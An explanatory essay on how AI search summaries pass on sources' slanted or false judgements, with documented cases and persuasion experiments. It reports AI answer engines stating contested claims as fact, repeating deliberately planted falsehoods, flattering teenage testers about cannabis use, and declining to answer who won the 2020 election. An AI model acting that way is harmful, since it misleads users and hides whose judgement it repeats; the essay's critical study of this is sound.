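Few people seem to click the sources cited in AI summaries. In a July 2025 article for the Pew Research Center, Athena Chapekis and Anna Lieb reported that, in browsing data from March of that year, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. At that rate, if 1,000 searches produced the answer about rent control, people would open one of its sources about ten times.

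Pew's comparison doesn't prove that the summaries reduced clicking, because Google shows summaries for some kinds of question more than others. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this with an experiment. They recruited 1,065 people in the US to install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews from Google's results and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 used Google as normal. (The extension sent the rest to AI Mode, but so many of them dropped out or got around it that the researchers treat those results as exploratory.)

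These are the results for searches that would normally produce an AI Overview:

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, excluding adverts | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

AI Overviews therefore reduced clicks by about 38%. For searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. The reduction came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where most of them appear. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change to their search results or weren't sure, and people found it just as easy to get information without the overviews.

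The 0.38 figure covers clicks from anywhere on the results page, both on links inside the overview and on ordinary results below it. The number of people who opened a page to check the overview must be smaller, and Pew's 1% suggests much smaller.

Fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less checking. Most people who click on search results are probably looking for an answer, and they have less reason to click once they have one. Some answers, such as when a match starts, contain no value judgement to discount. Neither study reports separate figures for contested questions, where people might be more inclined to check.

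However, not clicking has different consequences when there is an overview. Even with the overviews hidden, 54% of these searches led to no click on an outside website (excluding adverts), but people had mostly seen a list of titles and short extracts, each beside the name of a website. With an overview, they may have read a finished answer in a single voice, which could also affect what they think of the issue.

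Readers are less likely to click a citation when the answer states a source's opinion as fact. The words "the landlords' association argues" give them a reason to wonder about the other side. If the answer just makes a plain statement about housing supply, they have to open the link to discover that it is an opinion, and they have little reason to do that unless they already suspect it.

Readers who check later may not find the same links. Xu and colleagues ran many of their queries on more than one day. When a query produced an AI Overview in two successive runs, the two overviews cited exactly the same pages only 0.24% of the time. On average, about 16% of the distinct pages cited across the two overviews appeared in both.

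## What do the documented cases show?

Journalists, researchers and campaigners have repeatedly caught answer engines passing on slanted or false claims. Large studies count such errors but rarely trace a sentence in a live answer to the page it came from. In well-documented cases, someone typed a question, saved the answer and followed its links, so other people can see which judgement the engine repeated and how it handled the surrounding text.

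### National IQ scores

In 2024, Patrik Hermansson, a researcher with the anti-racism group Hope Not Hate, searched Google for the average IQ of different countries. AI Overviews answered with figures derived from the work of Richard Lynn, a psychologist whose research white supremacists have used to support racial hierarchies. According to People of Color in Tech (2024), WIRED confirmed this in October 2024 and found that Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot also drew on Lynn's work. People of Color in Tech calls Lynn's samples dubious and his methods questionable.

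The engines gave the figures as plain facts. A country's average IQ contains no loaded word like "choke off" and looks as factual as the country's area. But presenting it this way assumes that the people tested represent the country and that their scores describe something lasting about it. Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’*, an opinion article by the scientist David Robert Grimes, gives reasons to doubt the second assumption. Childhood iodine deficiency is associated with a loss of about 12 IQ points, and scores in Kenya rose by 26.3 points between 1984 and 1998 as nutrition, health and parents' literacy improved. A single undated figure for Kenya leaves out that change and makes a test result look like a national trait.

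Google replied that it wants AI Overviews to link to high-quality content, but that for some queries "there may not be a lot of high quality web content available". The company had already used this data-void explanation in May 2024, after an AI Overview presented a satirical answer to "How many rocks should I eat?" as serious. A geological software company had republished the satire, and Google wrote in *AI Overviews* that the overview had "faithfully linked" to one of the few sites that dealt with the question.

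A shortage of good pages may explain why the engines found Lynn's figures, but not why they left out the objections to them. One possible reason is that pages explaining why no reliable figure exists don't closely match a search for a figure. Nobody seems to have published a later check of the same searches, so it isn't clear whether the answers have changed.

### A campaigning group's doubt

Beers (2025), in *Anti-Transgender Disinformation in the Age of Algorithmic Search Summaries*, describes two ways Google's summaries passed on the views of groups that oppose or doubt gender transition. Beers supports transgender people's access to care and accuses several of these groups of spreading disinformation. The essay uses labels from the Southern Poverty Law Center, a US civil rights organisation that tracks extremist groups.

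Beers calls one of the two mechanisms the laundering of pseudoscience. The example is the popular search "how many trans people detransition", meaning how many stop identifying as transgender. Google's summary described the estimated rate as low, but added that there was "no definitive consensus due to limitations in research". The only source for that sentence was a blog post by the Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine (SEGM), titled "Accurate Transition Regret and Detransition Rates Are Unknown". The SPLC calls SEGM a "key hub of anti-LGBTQ+ pseudoscience". Beers says current evidence shows that detransition is rare and that the doubt is manufactured.

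The summary replaced "unknown", SEGM's assessment of the data, with "no definitive consensus", a claim about what experts in general think. One group's blog post is thin evidence for that claim. The summary could have attributed the doubt to SEGM in about the same number of words.

Restricting the engine to academic journals wouldn't necessarily have helped. The summary also cited three peer-reviewed articles, and SEGM had paid for two of them to be free to read. One argued that existing research on detransition was flawed, and the other argued that the detransition rate was higher than most reports suggest. Free articles are easier for an engine to use than paywalled ones, so a group that pays these fees can increase the supply of research it agrees with.

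Beers then tried 20 more queries about the rate of detransition. Google produced a summary for 18 of them, and all 18 cited at least one source that SEGM sponsored or had previously sponsored. This doesn't show that the summaries repeated the sources' judgements, because a summary could cite a sponsored paper for an uncontroversial figure. Paying to make a paper free to read is also a weaker connection than writing it. Beers doesn't report how many of the 18 summaries repeated the claim about consensus.

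Beers accepts that challenges to a scientific consensus are sometimes right, and credits transgender people with correcting an earlier consensus. But even if SEGM's doubt were justified, the summary's readers would not have learned from the sentence that it came from a group with a side in the dispute.

Naming the group may not always be enough for readers to recognise its views, either. The summary for "long-term effects of transitioning" linked a list of possible mental health problems to "Transgender Interventions Harm Children", a post by the American College of Pediatricians. Beers considers this organisation one of the most radical sources of anti-LGBTQ+ disinformation in the US, but its name is easy to confuse with that of the much larger American Academy of Pediatrics.

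### Religious advice in neutral words

Beers calls the other mechanism sanitising. Google's autocomplete feature suggested the search "is my child trans or confused", and the resulting summary cited eight sources. Six mostly supported children's right to identify as transgender. The other two came from Christian organisations, which explain their opposition in religious terms. Focus on the Family has described transgender identification as "a result of sin and deception entering the world". The other organisation is Unleash the Gospel, and this is how its post compares with the advice for which Google's summary cited it:

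| | Unleash the Gospel, as Beers describes it | Google's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to see | a therapist with a Christian perspective | "a therapist who specializes in gender identity issues" |
| Purpose | to reverse the child's transgender identification | none given |
| Language about the child | "steeped in lies, self-hatred, and self-sabotage" | "don't rush to label your child as trans" |

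Beers considers the post's advice conversion therapy, but in the summary it reads like something any family doctor might suggest. The summary removed the religious language that would have shown parents what kind of source the advice came from. The rent-control answer at least kept the landlords' loaded verb, so an alert reader might have wondered who chose it.

It also removed so much that it's debatable whether the source's judgement survived. A parent who looked for a specialist in gender identity might well find one who supports transition, which is the opposite of what the post recommends. The caution about "labelling" clearly remains, as does the assumption that a professional should confirm a child's identity. Beers objects to that assumption, though many people with no connection to either organisation would share it.

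The wording of the question may also have contributed. Beers notes that supporters of transgender people rarely use the word "confused" in this sense, while both Christian pages use the phrase "gender confusion". The word could have brought in those pages or influenced the tone of the answer, and one search isn't enough to tell which. The essay includes no reply from Google, and it describes the answers only as they were in early 2025.

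### A conspiracy theory as one side of a debate

The "15-minute city" is a planning idea in which people can reach most daily needs close to home. Conspiracy theorists claim that it's a plot by a global elite to monitor and control residents. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam compared Google's results for this subject and for "chemtrails", the belief that aircraft trails are part of a programme to modify the weather. For a week in January 2026, they collected results for general searches and for searches in believers' language, such as "15 minute city segregation".

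Most AI Overviews for the conspiratorial searches rejected the theories, though they often did little more than call them misinformation. The overviews rarely presented chemtrails as a serious possibility. But 12.5% of those on 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

One of the searches was "15 minute cities versus smart cities control". According to the overview, a 15-minute city is about design, a smart city is about technology, and control is the aspect where "critics focus their backlash, blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". "Critics" could mean privacy lawyers or people who expect the government to lock them in their district. It is also unclear whether the critics or the technology is blurring the lines.

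This example is less clear-cut than the researchers suggest. Sensors and cameras in cities raise real questions about surveillance, and the searcher had asked about smart cities and control. The 12.5% therefore depends on where the researchers drew the line between a conspiracy theory and a reasonable worry. They also don't name a source page for the sentence, so the model may have produced the vague compromise itself.

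Google told Kasianenko and colleagues that AI Overviews, like traditional search, "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query". That fairly describes how a believer's vocabulary can retrieve believers' pages. But as the researchers point out, Google demoted chemtrail content after criticism in 2015, and the better answers about chemtrails suggest that it can do more than match words. The chemtrail theory is also older and has had more time to attract articles debunking it, which might explain some of the difference. The researchers don't report whether Google has changed the answers.

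### Complaints from conservatives

In July 2026, users compared Google's AI Overviews for "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and "is it ok to only want a black doctor?", which took noticeably different approaches. Katie Miller, an American political adviser and podcaster, called the result "peak woke". Google replied that the response seemed to be "picking up particular web pages for this specific search", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026). It added that its Gemini chatbot didn't answer this way, and promised to investigate.

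Companies rarely say that an answer's slant came from retrieved pages. Gemini, a related system without those pages, apparently answered differently, which offers some support for Google's explanation. The comparison isn't a clean test because the two products differ in other ways, and Google didn't identify the pages.

If Google was right, each answer may have followed its sources faithfully. A search about black doctors might return articles about patients who fear discrimination, while a search about white doctors might return hospital policies on racist requests. Each answer could be reasonable on its own, but together they would still set a double standard that no single author had proposed.

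The Washington Free Beacon's *‘It Was a Fatal Right-Wing Terrorist Incident’* raised a second complaint, about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. When asked for a recent US assassination "motivated by right-wing ideology", ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all named Kirk's, though ChatGPT added that investigators hadn't confirmed such a motive. Utah officials had described Tyler Robinson, the man charged with the killing, as left-leaning. In a text message quoted in court records, Robinson wrote that he had had enough of Kirk's "hatred".

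The conservative outlet blames the mainstream media that chatbots learn from, but it didn't trace any of the answers to an article. The answers may have other causes. The question was worded as if there had been a recent right-wing assassination, and coverage of Kirk's death repeatedly used "right-wing" to describe him. Gemini also wrote that researchers had identified the killing as the only fatal right-wing terrorist incident in the first half of 2025, which can't be true because Kirk was killed in September. Gemini seems to have attached his name to a count that covered an earlier period.

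Some of Perplexity's other answers are more relevant to framing. It described the Capitol riot as "widely recognized as an example of right-wing political violence", but violence during the 2020 George Floyd protests as "part of a complex social context". It applied a label more readily to the riot, and a fact-checker who looked at only one of the two answers would miss the difference. Again, there's no evidence of which source, if any, the difference came from.

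After the Washington Free Beacon asked for comment, Perplexity described Robinson as "increasingly left-leaning". Gemini named a different victim, the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman, and Google said its engineers couldn't reproduce the original answer. Tech Policy Press' *What Does It Take to Moderate AI Overviews* quotes a defence that summaries are only as reliable as their sources, and that even police were correcting their statements in the days after Kirk's death. That might excuse an answer written in those first few days, but not one that contradicts its own dates.

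### Self-promotion

Businesses have a reason to want answer engines to repeat their praise of themselves. A journalist showed how little effort this can take by publishing one blog post claiming to be a world-champion hot-dog eater. Myle reports in *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* that Google's AI search features were repeating the claim as fact within 24 hours.

The search consultant Lily Ray got a similar result by inventing an update to Google's ranking system and describing it in a handful of posts. AI Overviews and Perplexity cited the update as real within a day, according to *When Its AI Gets It Wrong, Google Blames Your Website* (Bernstein, 2026). Bernstein's company sells advice on how to appear in AI answers, so it benefits if businesses worry about this. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports that an Oregon man and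 an accomplice are accused of taking $1.3 million from dozens of women, using AI Overviews to help him pass as an American football player.

All three claims were invented facts on subjects that nobody else had written about. These cases don't show that a manufacturer could get an answer engine to repeat its claim that its headphones are the best on the market, because that claim would have to compete with thousands of other pages. A new brand or an obscure treatment is more like these cases, because the seller may have written most of what has been published about it.

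In ordinary searches, Kasianenko and colleagues found that AI Overviews tended to feature more commercial results than the conventional list did. One Overview cited an Amazon page selling a book by a prominent conspiracy theorist. A reader who saw only Amazon's name would have little reason to suspect the author's views, and a page selling a book is unlikely to point out what's wrong with it. The researchers don't say which sentence the page supported, so the case shows that an answer cited a commercial source, but not that it repeated the source's praise for the book.

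### Propaganda under a magazine's name

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In mid-July 2026, they put all 30 questions to six chatbots and the largest search engines.

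One question was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after receiving medical treatment there. Meta AI answered, "The claim comes from a report by French magazine Le Point in 2025." Le Point had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine.

Of all the cases, this is the closest to Klein's original idea of laundering, because someone deliberately disguised the claim's origin before the engine found it. The answer named a source in the sentence, as careful writing should, but that source was Le Point, the victim of the forgery. Readers who trust Le Point would have trusted the story more because of the attribution. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

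Other answers were much better. When asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT warned that the numbers "appear to originate from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts". Every chatbot and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. A false story like this is also a framing in Entman's sense, since its purpose is to shift the blame.

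The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. The summaries in search engines debunked them less often, though still in most cases. Google's usually did, Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The summaries left false stories unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did, and the chatbots less often. But the standard for ordinary results was lenient, because one relevant page that didn't repeat the falsehood was enough to pass, even if no one would have clicked on it.

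Microsoft said its answers were grounded in search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Bing no longer shows a summary for the failed queries that NPR shared. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and that such queries are rare, but said it had already updated some responses. DuckDuckGo made a similar objection and said it continuously fixes answers that users flag.

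False stories are easier to test for than slanted ones because a fact-checker can show that they are false. NewsGuard has also found that chatbots sometimes gave answers that weren't provably false but used language resembling Chinese propaganda, more often in Mandarin than in English. This is closer to passing on a source's framing, although models may also learn such language in training, before they retrieve any sources.

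### A habit that Reddit users defend

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, ran more than 2,600 tests for *Google Search* between May and July 2026, using accounts registered to an 11-year-old and to 15-year-olds. One tester asked about the habit of smoking cannabis right after waking up every morning. The AI Overview described the practice as "heavily debated". It also included Reddit users' advice about strains and doses, and a question about whether the user wanted to "moderate the habit or optimize it for daily productivity".

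The phrase "heavily debated" has much the same effect as "no definitive consensus". People do debate the habit on Reddit, but most of them have it or have tried to stop, and their discussion starts from daily use. The answer engine copied that starting point. A page by a paediatrician would probably have begun with the risks to a teenager, and it wouldn't have presented productivity as one of two reasonable goals.

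The model may have added the last question itself. Common Sense Media lists other responses that congratulated testers on smoking cannabis but didn't mention Reddit, so the engine's cheerful tone can't have come only from its sources.

Google called its AI search features "an incredibly useful way for kids and teens to learn" in a statement quoted in PBS News' *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children, new report finds*. It also told the organisation behind the report that it had made changes to address some of the prompts, but the organisation hadn't verified those changes before it published its findings.

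### Who is responsible for the sentence

Google often defends its answers by pointing to the quality of the linked pages. After The Guardian criticised several AI Overviews on health, the company told Tom's Guide that its clinicians had found much of the information "not inaccurate" and supported by high-quality websites (*'We work to make broad improvements'*). Google still removed the overviews for two searches about the normal range for liver tests, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026).

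Showing that a claim appears on the cited page answers the accusation that an answer engine made it up, but not the accusation that the engine presented a source's judgement as fact. Copilot's claim about NATO was also on the page it cited.

Search Engine Roundtable noted that Google has claimed copyright in its search results, including AI Overviews, in legal disputes over who may copy them, yet it attributed the answer about doctors to other people's web pages.

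In May 2026, Munich Regional Court I held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews that linked two publishers to fraud. Bernstein reports that the court treated the overviews as new statements rather than neutral summaries, and that the ruling is under appeal. The accusations appeared in none of the cited sources, so the case doesn't settle who would be responsible if an engine accurately repeated someone else's slanted claim.

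### One incident, four complaints

In August 2026, people discovered that Google's AI Overviews sometimes treated being alone with a member of a particular group as an emergency. In *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, Tangermann and Christian (2026) reported this as racism. Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) summarises their tests, in which "I'm alone with an African" produced advice to lock the door and call the emergency services. In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, the search researcher Bhaskar Mitra (2026) saw Islamophobia. In *Call 911?*, written for the conservative Media Research Center, Pariseau (2026) found bias against Christians and white people. Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) covered a complaint about nationality.

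| Account | Warning or call to the police | Harmless answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shopifreaks, on Futurism's tests | African, Indian, Pakistani | British |
| Mitra | Muslim | Christian, Hindu |
| Pariseau | Christian, white | – |
| Euronews | Algerian | French |

Two of these accounts conflict over Christians, and both may be accurate. Mitra thinks answers almost certainly varied with the user's location and the time of the search, and that Google may also pick at random among the model's likely responses. Each person could therefore have collected genuine screenshots that supported a different accusation. Google admitted that the results weren't what they should be and said the inconsistent warnings affected more than one group. Nobody has traced the warnings to a web page, so there's no basis for saying the model inherited them from a source.

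Small changes in wording can also change the answer. Beers found that "detransition rate" and "detransition rates" produced different percentages from different sources. A user's location can determine whether they get an answer. In October 2026, Google's AI Mode declined to tell users in the US who had won the 2020 presidential election but named Joe Biden for users in several other countries. Google called this a technical gap. Molloy (2026) objects in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that nobody outside the company can check that explanation.

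A case is therefore good evidence that an engine gave a particular answer at least once, but weaker evidence of why. In most of these examples, the answer is linked to a source because it cites the page and resembles its text, and neither proves that the sentence came from that page. The link is strongest when someone planted a claim that existed nowhere else, as with the hot-dog champion, because the model could hardly have got it from anywhere else.

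The documented cases also can't show how often answer engines pass on their sources' value judgements. People publish the answers that shock them and rarely mention the dull ones they saw first. Even the tests that report percentages used questions chosen to cause trouble, so Google is right that they don't represent ordinary use. For example, the figure of an eighth from a study of overviews on 15-minute cities can't be applied to overviews on all contested subjects. When a company fixes or removes an answer after a complaint, others also find it harder to check the original or learn whether similar questions still go wrong.

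The selection exaggerates the problem, but it probably also hides part of it. An answer that tells people to call the police on their guests will attract attention within hours. A specialist noticed the advice from Unleash the Gospel only by opening the link and comparing the two texts, which very few readers do. Collections of cases probably contain too many absurd answers and too few of the plausible ones in which a source's judgement is hardest to see.

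## Do readers take on the framing of the answer?

People tend to move towards the side an answer takes. The shifts in experiments are often modest, and researchers have usually measured them within minutes. Most of these experiments measure stance, such as whether someone now favours a policy. Only one experiment described here, on an older search feature, also tested whether people adopted the kind of reasoning they had read, which is closer to framing.

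### Ranked results and featured snippets

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Biased search rankings shifted these voters' preferences by 20% or more, and the researchers could disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it.

Later studies looked at featured snippets, the boxed passages from a single web page that Google placed above its results before it had AI summaries. Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements*, asked 96 people in the UK whether medical treatments work, such as melatonin for jet lag. After people saw a results page with a wrong snippet, their share of correct answers fell from 62.5% to 32.3%. With a correct snippet, it rose from 60.4% to 75.0%.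 People became more confident in both cases, though they couldn't open the pages to check.

Those questions had right answers. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) covered three debated topics instead: school uniforms, intellectual property rights and whether obesity is a disease. Its 182 participants had weak opinions or none on these topics. Each saw a snippet that took one side, followed by nine results that alternated between the two sides. On a seven-point scale, people who saw a supportive snippet became 0.55 points more supportive on average, and people who saw an opposing one became 0.28 points less supportive. The gap between the groups was 0.70 standard deviations, which is fairly large.

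The researchers also sorted people's reasons into seven kinds, such as moral, economic and functional (what works). Of the 99 people who hadn't already given the snippet's kind of reason, 32% gave one after the search. If people had picked among the seven kinds at random, about 14% would have done so.

This is the most direct evidence that readers take on a frame, but the 14% is a poor benchmark because people don't choose reasons at random, and moral objections to school uniforms may be common. The other nine results also contained reasons. A fairer test would compare people who saw the moral snippet with people who saw a different snippet above the same results.

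Featured snippets show the title and address of the page they quote. One participant distrusted a snippet because it didn't seem to come from a reputable source. A summary that blends several pages gives readers less chance to distrust a claim because of its source.

### One-sided summaries of balanced results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested AI summaries directly in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. (This is a different team from the one that checked the claims in AI Overviews.) In April 2025 they showed 2,004 US adults a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed 12 results in random order, with four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral.

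A control group saw only these 12 results. The others also saw a 100-word summary, at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. Everyone then rated the subject on six-point scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, foolish to wise), said how likely they were to consume the product, and gave their view on a related policy, such as restricting sales of raw milk.

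These are the shifts towards the summary's side, compared with the control group:

| Shift in standard deviations | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intention | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| Policy view | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation would move someone from the middle of the control group to above about 60% of it. Each kind of summary shifted attitudes by just under 0.4 points, in opposite directions, so the two groups ended up almost 0.8 points apart after seeing the same search results.

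The study doesn't establish that warnings of harm influence intentions and policy views more than promises of benefit do. The table seems to show this pattern, but the differences between its two columns were not themselves significant.

AI summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle, but placement did not clearly affect intentions or policy views. The researchers' averages imply that a summary in the middle moved attitudes by about 0.3 points and one at the top by about 0.5. Moving summaries down the page would therefore weaken their influence on attitudes but not remove it.

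The design isolates emphasis well, since the summaries contained nothing that wasn't already in the results. But people in the summary groups read one side's points twice, so repetition may explain part of the effect. Because the results were balanced, the experiment resembles an engine that retrieves both sides and reports only one. A live engine with one-sided sources might have more influence, since readers would find no opposing results below the summary.

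Other features of the experiment could make its effects larger or smaller than those in ordinary use. The participants hadn't chosen the question and couldn't click on the results, which had invented web addresses. The slant was also deliberate and complete, so the material was more extreme than people would usually see, as it was in the purchase experiment by Alessa and colleagues.

A model's default slant seems to have a weaker effect. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, studied summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and American student protests in 1968. In one part of the study, 1,912 people read either GPT-4o's default summaries or the matching Wikipedia entries. AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *AI's hidden bias*, includes a quote calling the effects "modest" and warning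 that they could add up for people who often ask chatbots for facts.

### Familiarity and trust in AI

In the experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, people who were less familiar with a subject were more easily persuaded of its benefits. Each extra point of familiarity on a six-point scale reduced the effect of a benefit summary on attitudes by 0.19 points. Familiarity did not clearly reduce the effect of harm summaries.

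*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (August 2026) reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The AI gave people information that either favoured or opposed the system, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes to the system, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had already heard of ranked-choice voting. Answer engines may therefore influence people most on subjects they are looking up for the first time, when they are also least able to recognise a slant.

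The two experiments found different effects of trust in AI. In the experiment by Xu, Dash and colleagues, each extra point of trust on a six-point scale increased the effect of a benefit summary on attitudes by 0.25 points. Trust made no clear difference to how summaries of harms affected attitudes, but it increased their effect on intentions and policy views. In the ranked-choice experiment, people who already trusted AI were less susceptible to slanted information.

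One possible reason is that Xu, Dash and colleagues measured trust after people had seen the page. Someone who found the summary convincing may have rated AI as more trustworthy because of it, which would produce the same pattern even if earlier trust had no effect. The researchers also measured familiarity afterwards, so the familiarity result has the same weakness. The ranked-choice experiment, by contrast, concerned trust that people already had.

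The two studies may also mean different things by trust. The ranked-choice experiment treated the "machine heuristic" as a separate trait. This is roughly the belief that machines are more objective or accurate than people, and it made people more susceptible. If the analysis accounted for that belief, the remaining effect of trust may have reflected something closer to experience with AI. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that frequent users of AI trust AI search results more. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) found that people who knew more about AI were slightly less affected by biased chatbots. So some people who trust AI may also know its faults well.

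The experiments also differ in subject and format, so these explanations are guesses. An easy way to test the first would be to measure people's trust before they read a summary like those about raw milk.

### The same words with and without a name

All these experiments show that a slanted answer can persuade people. Laundering involves the further claim that an answer persuades more when it drops the name of whoever made the judgement. Researchers could test this by showing some people "The landlords' association argues that rent control would choke off the supply of new homes" and others the same sentence without the attribution, then comparing their views. No published experiment seems to have done this with AI answers.

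There is some reason to expect a difference, because people resist speakers they think are biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, including one about the benefits of rent control. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view while staying truthful. Without a warning about bias, people's agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

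Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Their agreement fell by 0.93 points, 23% less than among people who got no warning. Another group also read about the possible political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. They also wrote more in the conversation and argued back more. How much people trusted AI made no clear difference to the effect of the warnings.

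If a landlords' association's name works like these warnings, removing it would make the claim about housing supply noticeably more persuasive. But the warnings were about the AI as a whole, not a source it quoted, and most of the persuasive effect remained despite them. Warnings also don't always help. According to an abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, people who wrote with a biased AI assistant moved towards its position whether or not they had read a warning about the bias. That may be because the assistant influenced their own writing, which is harder to resist than someone else's argument.

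Other experiments suggest that a name might matter less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The effect did not differ significantly whether the messages were labeled as written by an expert AI model, labeled as written by a human policy expert, or not labeled. But neither label gave readers a reason to suspect a motive, such as a landlords' association's obvious interest in rent control.

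Readers don't always trust the engine more than the original speaker, though the concern about laundering also assumes they do. Li and Aral showed identical text to 4,927 US adults, who trusted it less when they believed it came from AI search rather than traditional search. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, found that Americans rated news attributed to AI as negatively as news from the other side's outlets. A reader who dislikes AI but respects landlords could find a landlord's claim less persuasive when the engine states it as its own.

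Links may restore some of this lost trust. Li and Aral found that adding references made people trust AI search results more, even when the references were invalid or invented. People interviewed in the US and India for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* tended to treat linked sources as an assurance that an answer was accurate. Since readers rarely open those links, a link to a newspaper could make the landlords' judgement more credible without readers learning that it came from the landlords.

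*Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) reports the closest experiment on displaying sources, which measured agreement as well as trust. In it, 394 people researched a contested subject, such as universal health care, with a chatbot that searched the web. One group saw no sources. The other four saw them in a collapsible list, in pop-up cards, at the foot of the answer or in a sidebar beside the relevant text. Only the sidebar clearly changed how far people agreed with the claim they were researching, and it increased agreement.

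This result doesn't suggest that visible sources make readers more sceptical, but it is weak evidence about laundering. The sidebar's effect was only just significant. People read different answers because these came from live searches, and the researchers didn't slant the answers in a particular direction. A source card can also name the newspaper but not the speaker.

The effect of naming a source probably depends on the source and the reader. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, showed 682 Americans false political stories followed by AI fact-checks that cited sources from the reader's own side, the other side or a third party. Citing a source from the reader's own side made the correction more effective when the false story also favoured that side. Every fact-check named a source, so the study can't show how leaving out the name affects readers.

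A tenant reading the rent-control sentence might discount the claim on seeing the landlords' name, while a landlord might find it more convincing. If an experiment reported only the average effect, these reactions could cancel out and the name could appear to make no difference, even though it had helped both readers apply their own judgement.

It is also unclear how long these effects last. Xu, Dash and colleagues asked for people's views straight after they looked at the page, and DiGiuseppe and Robison asked at the end of the conversation. An effect of a quarter of a standard deviation might disappear by the next day, or it might grow if someone reads similar answers every week. Naming the speaker might also protect readers much less after a month, if they remember the claim that rent control is bad for building but forget that the landlords made it.

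## What would a fair answer look like, and how can an engine give one?

An answer engine that never passed on a judgement would give worse answers. If someone asks what smoking does to the body, the answer should state that smoking is harmful. "Harmful" is a value judgement, since it counts illness and early death as bad, but hardly anyone disagrees with it. Writing "health organisations argue that smoking is harmful" would suggest a dispute that doesn't exist.

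Some judgements are also hard to separate from the facts. Philosophers call words such as "cruel" thick concepts because they describe and evaluate at once. If a source describes a guard who beat prisoners for fun as "cruel", and a summary calls the guard "strict", the summary loses information as well as a judgement. Listing the beatings would keep the information, but someone still has to choose which acts to list. Every summary leaves out most of what its sources contain, so whoever writes it has to treat some things as more important than others.

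A fair answer will therefore contain judgements. The fault lies in stating a judgement as fact when informed people seriously disagree about it, or in letting one side's concerns decide what the answer covers. An engine could try to avoid this by giving each side equal room, weighting views by the evidence, attributing every contested judgement, or declining to summarise. For the invented question about whether a city should adopt rent control, and the same five pages, these standards might produce the following answers:

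| Standard | Answer |
|---|---|
| Equal room | "Supporters say rent control keeps families in their homes. Opponents say it reduces the supply of new homes." |
| Weight by evidence | "Rent control helps existing tenants stay longer, though some owners sell up. Its effect on building depends largely on whether the law exempts new homes." |
| Attribution | "The landlords' association argues that rent control would choke off the supply of new homes. The tenants' union argues that it would help families stay in the district." |
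| No summary | a list of links to the five pages |

### Equal room and false balance

An engine that gives each side equal room doesn't have to decide who is right, and it can't favour the landlords just because three of the five pages treat supply as the main issue. Anyone can roughly check the balance by counting sentences. Equal room suits questions on which people mainly disagree about what matters.

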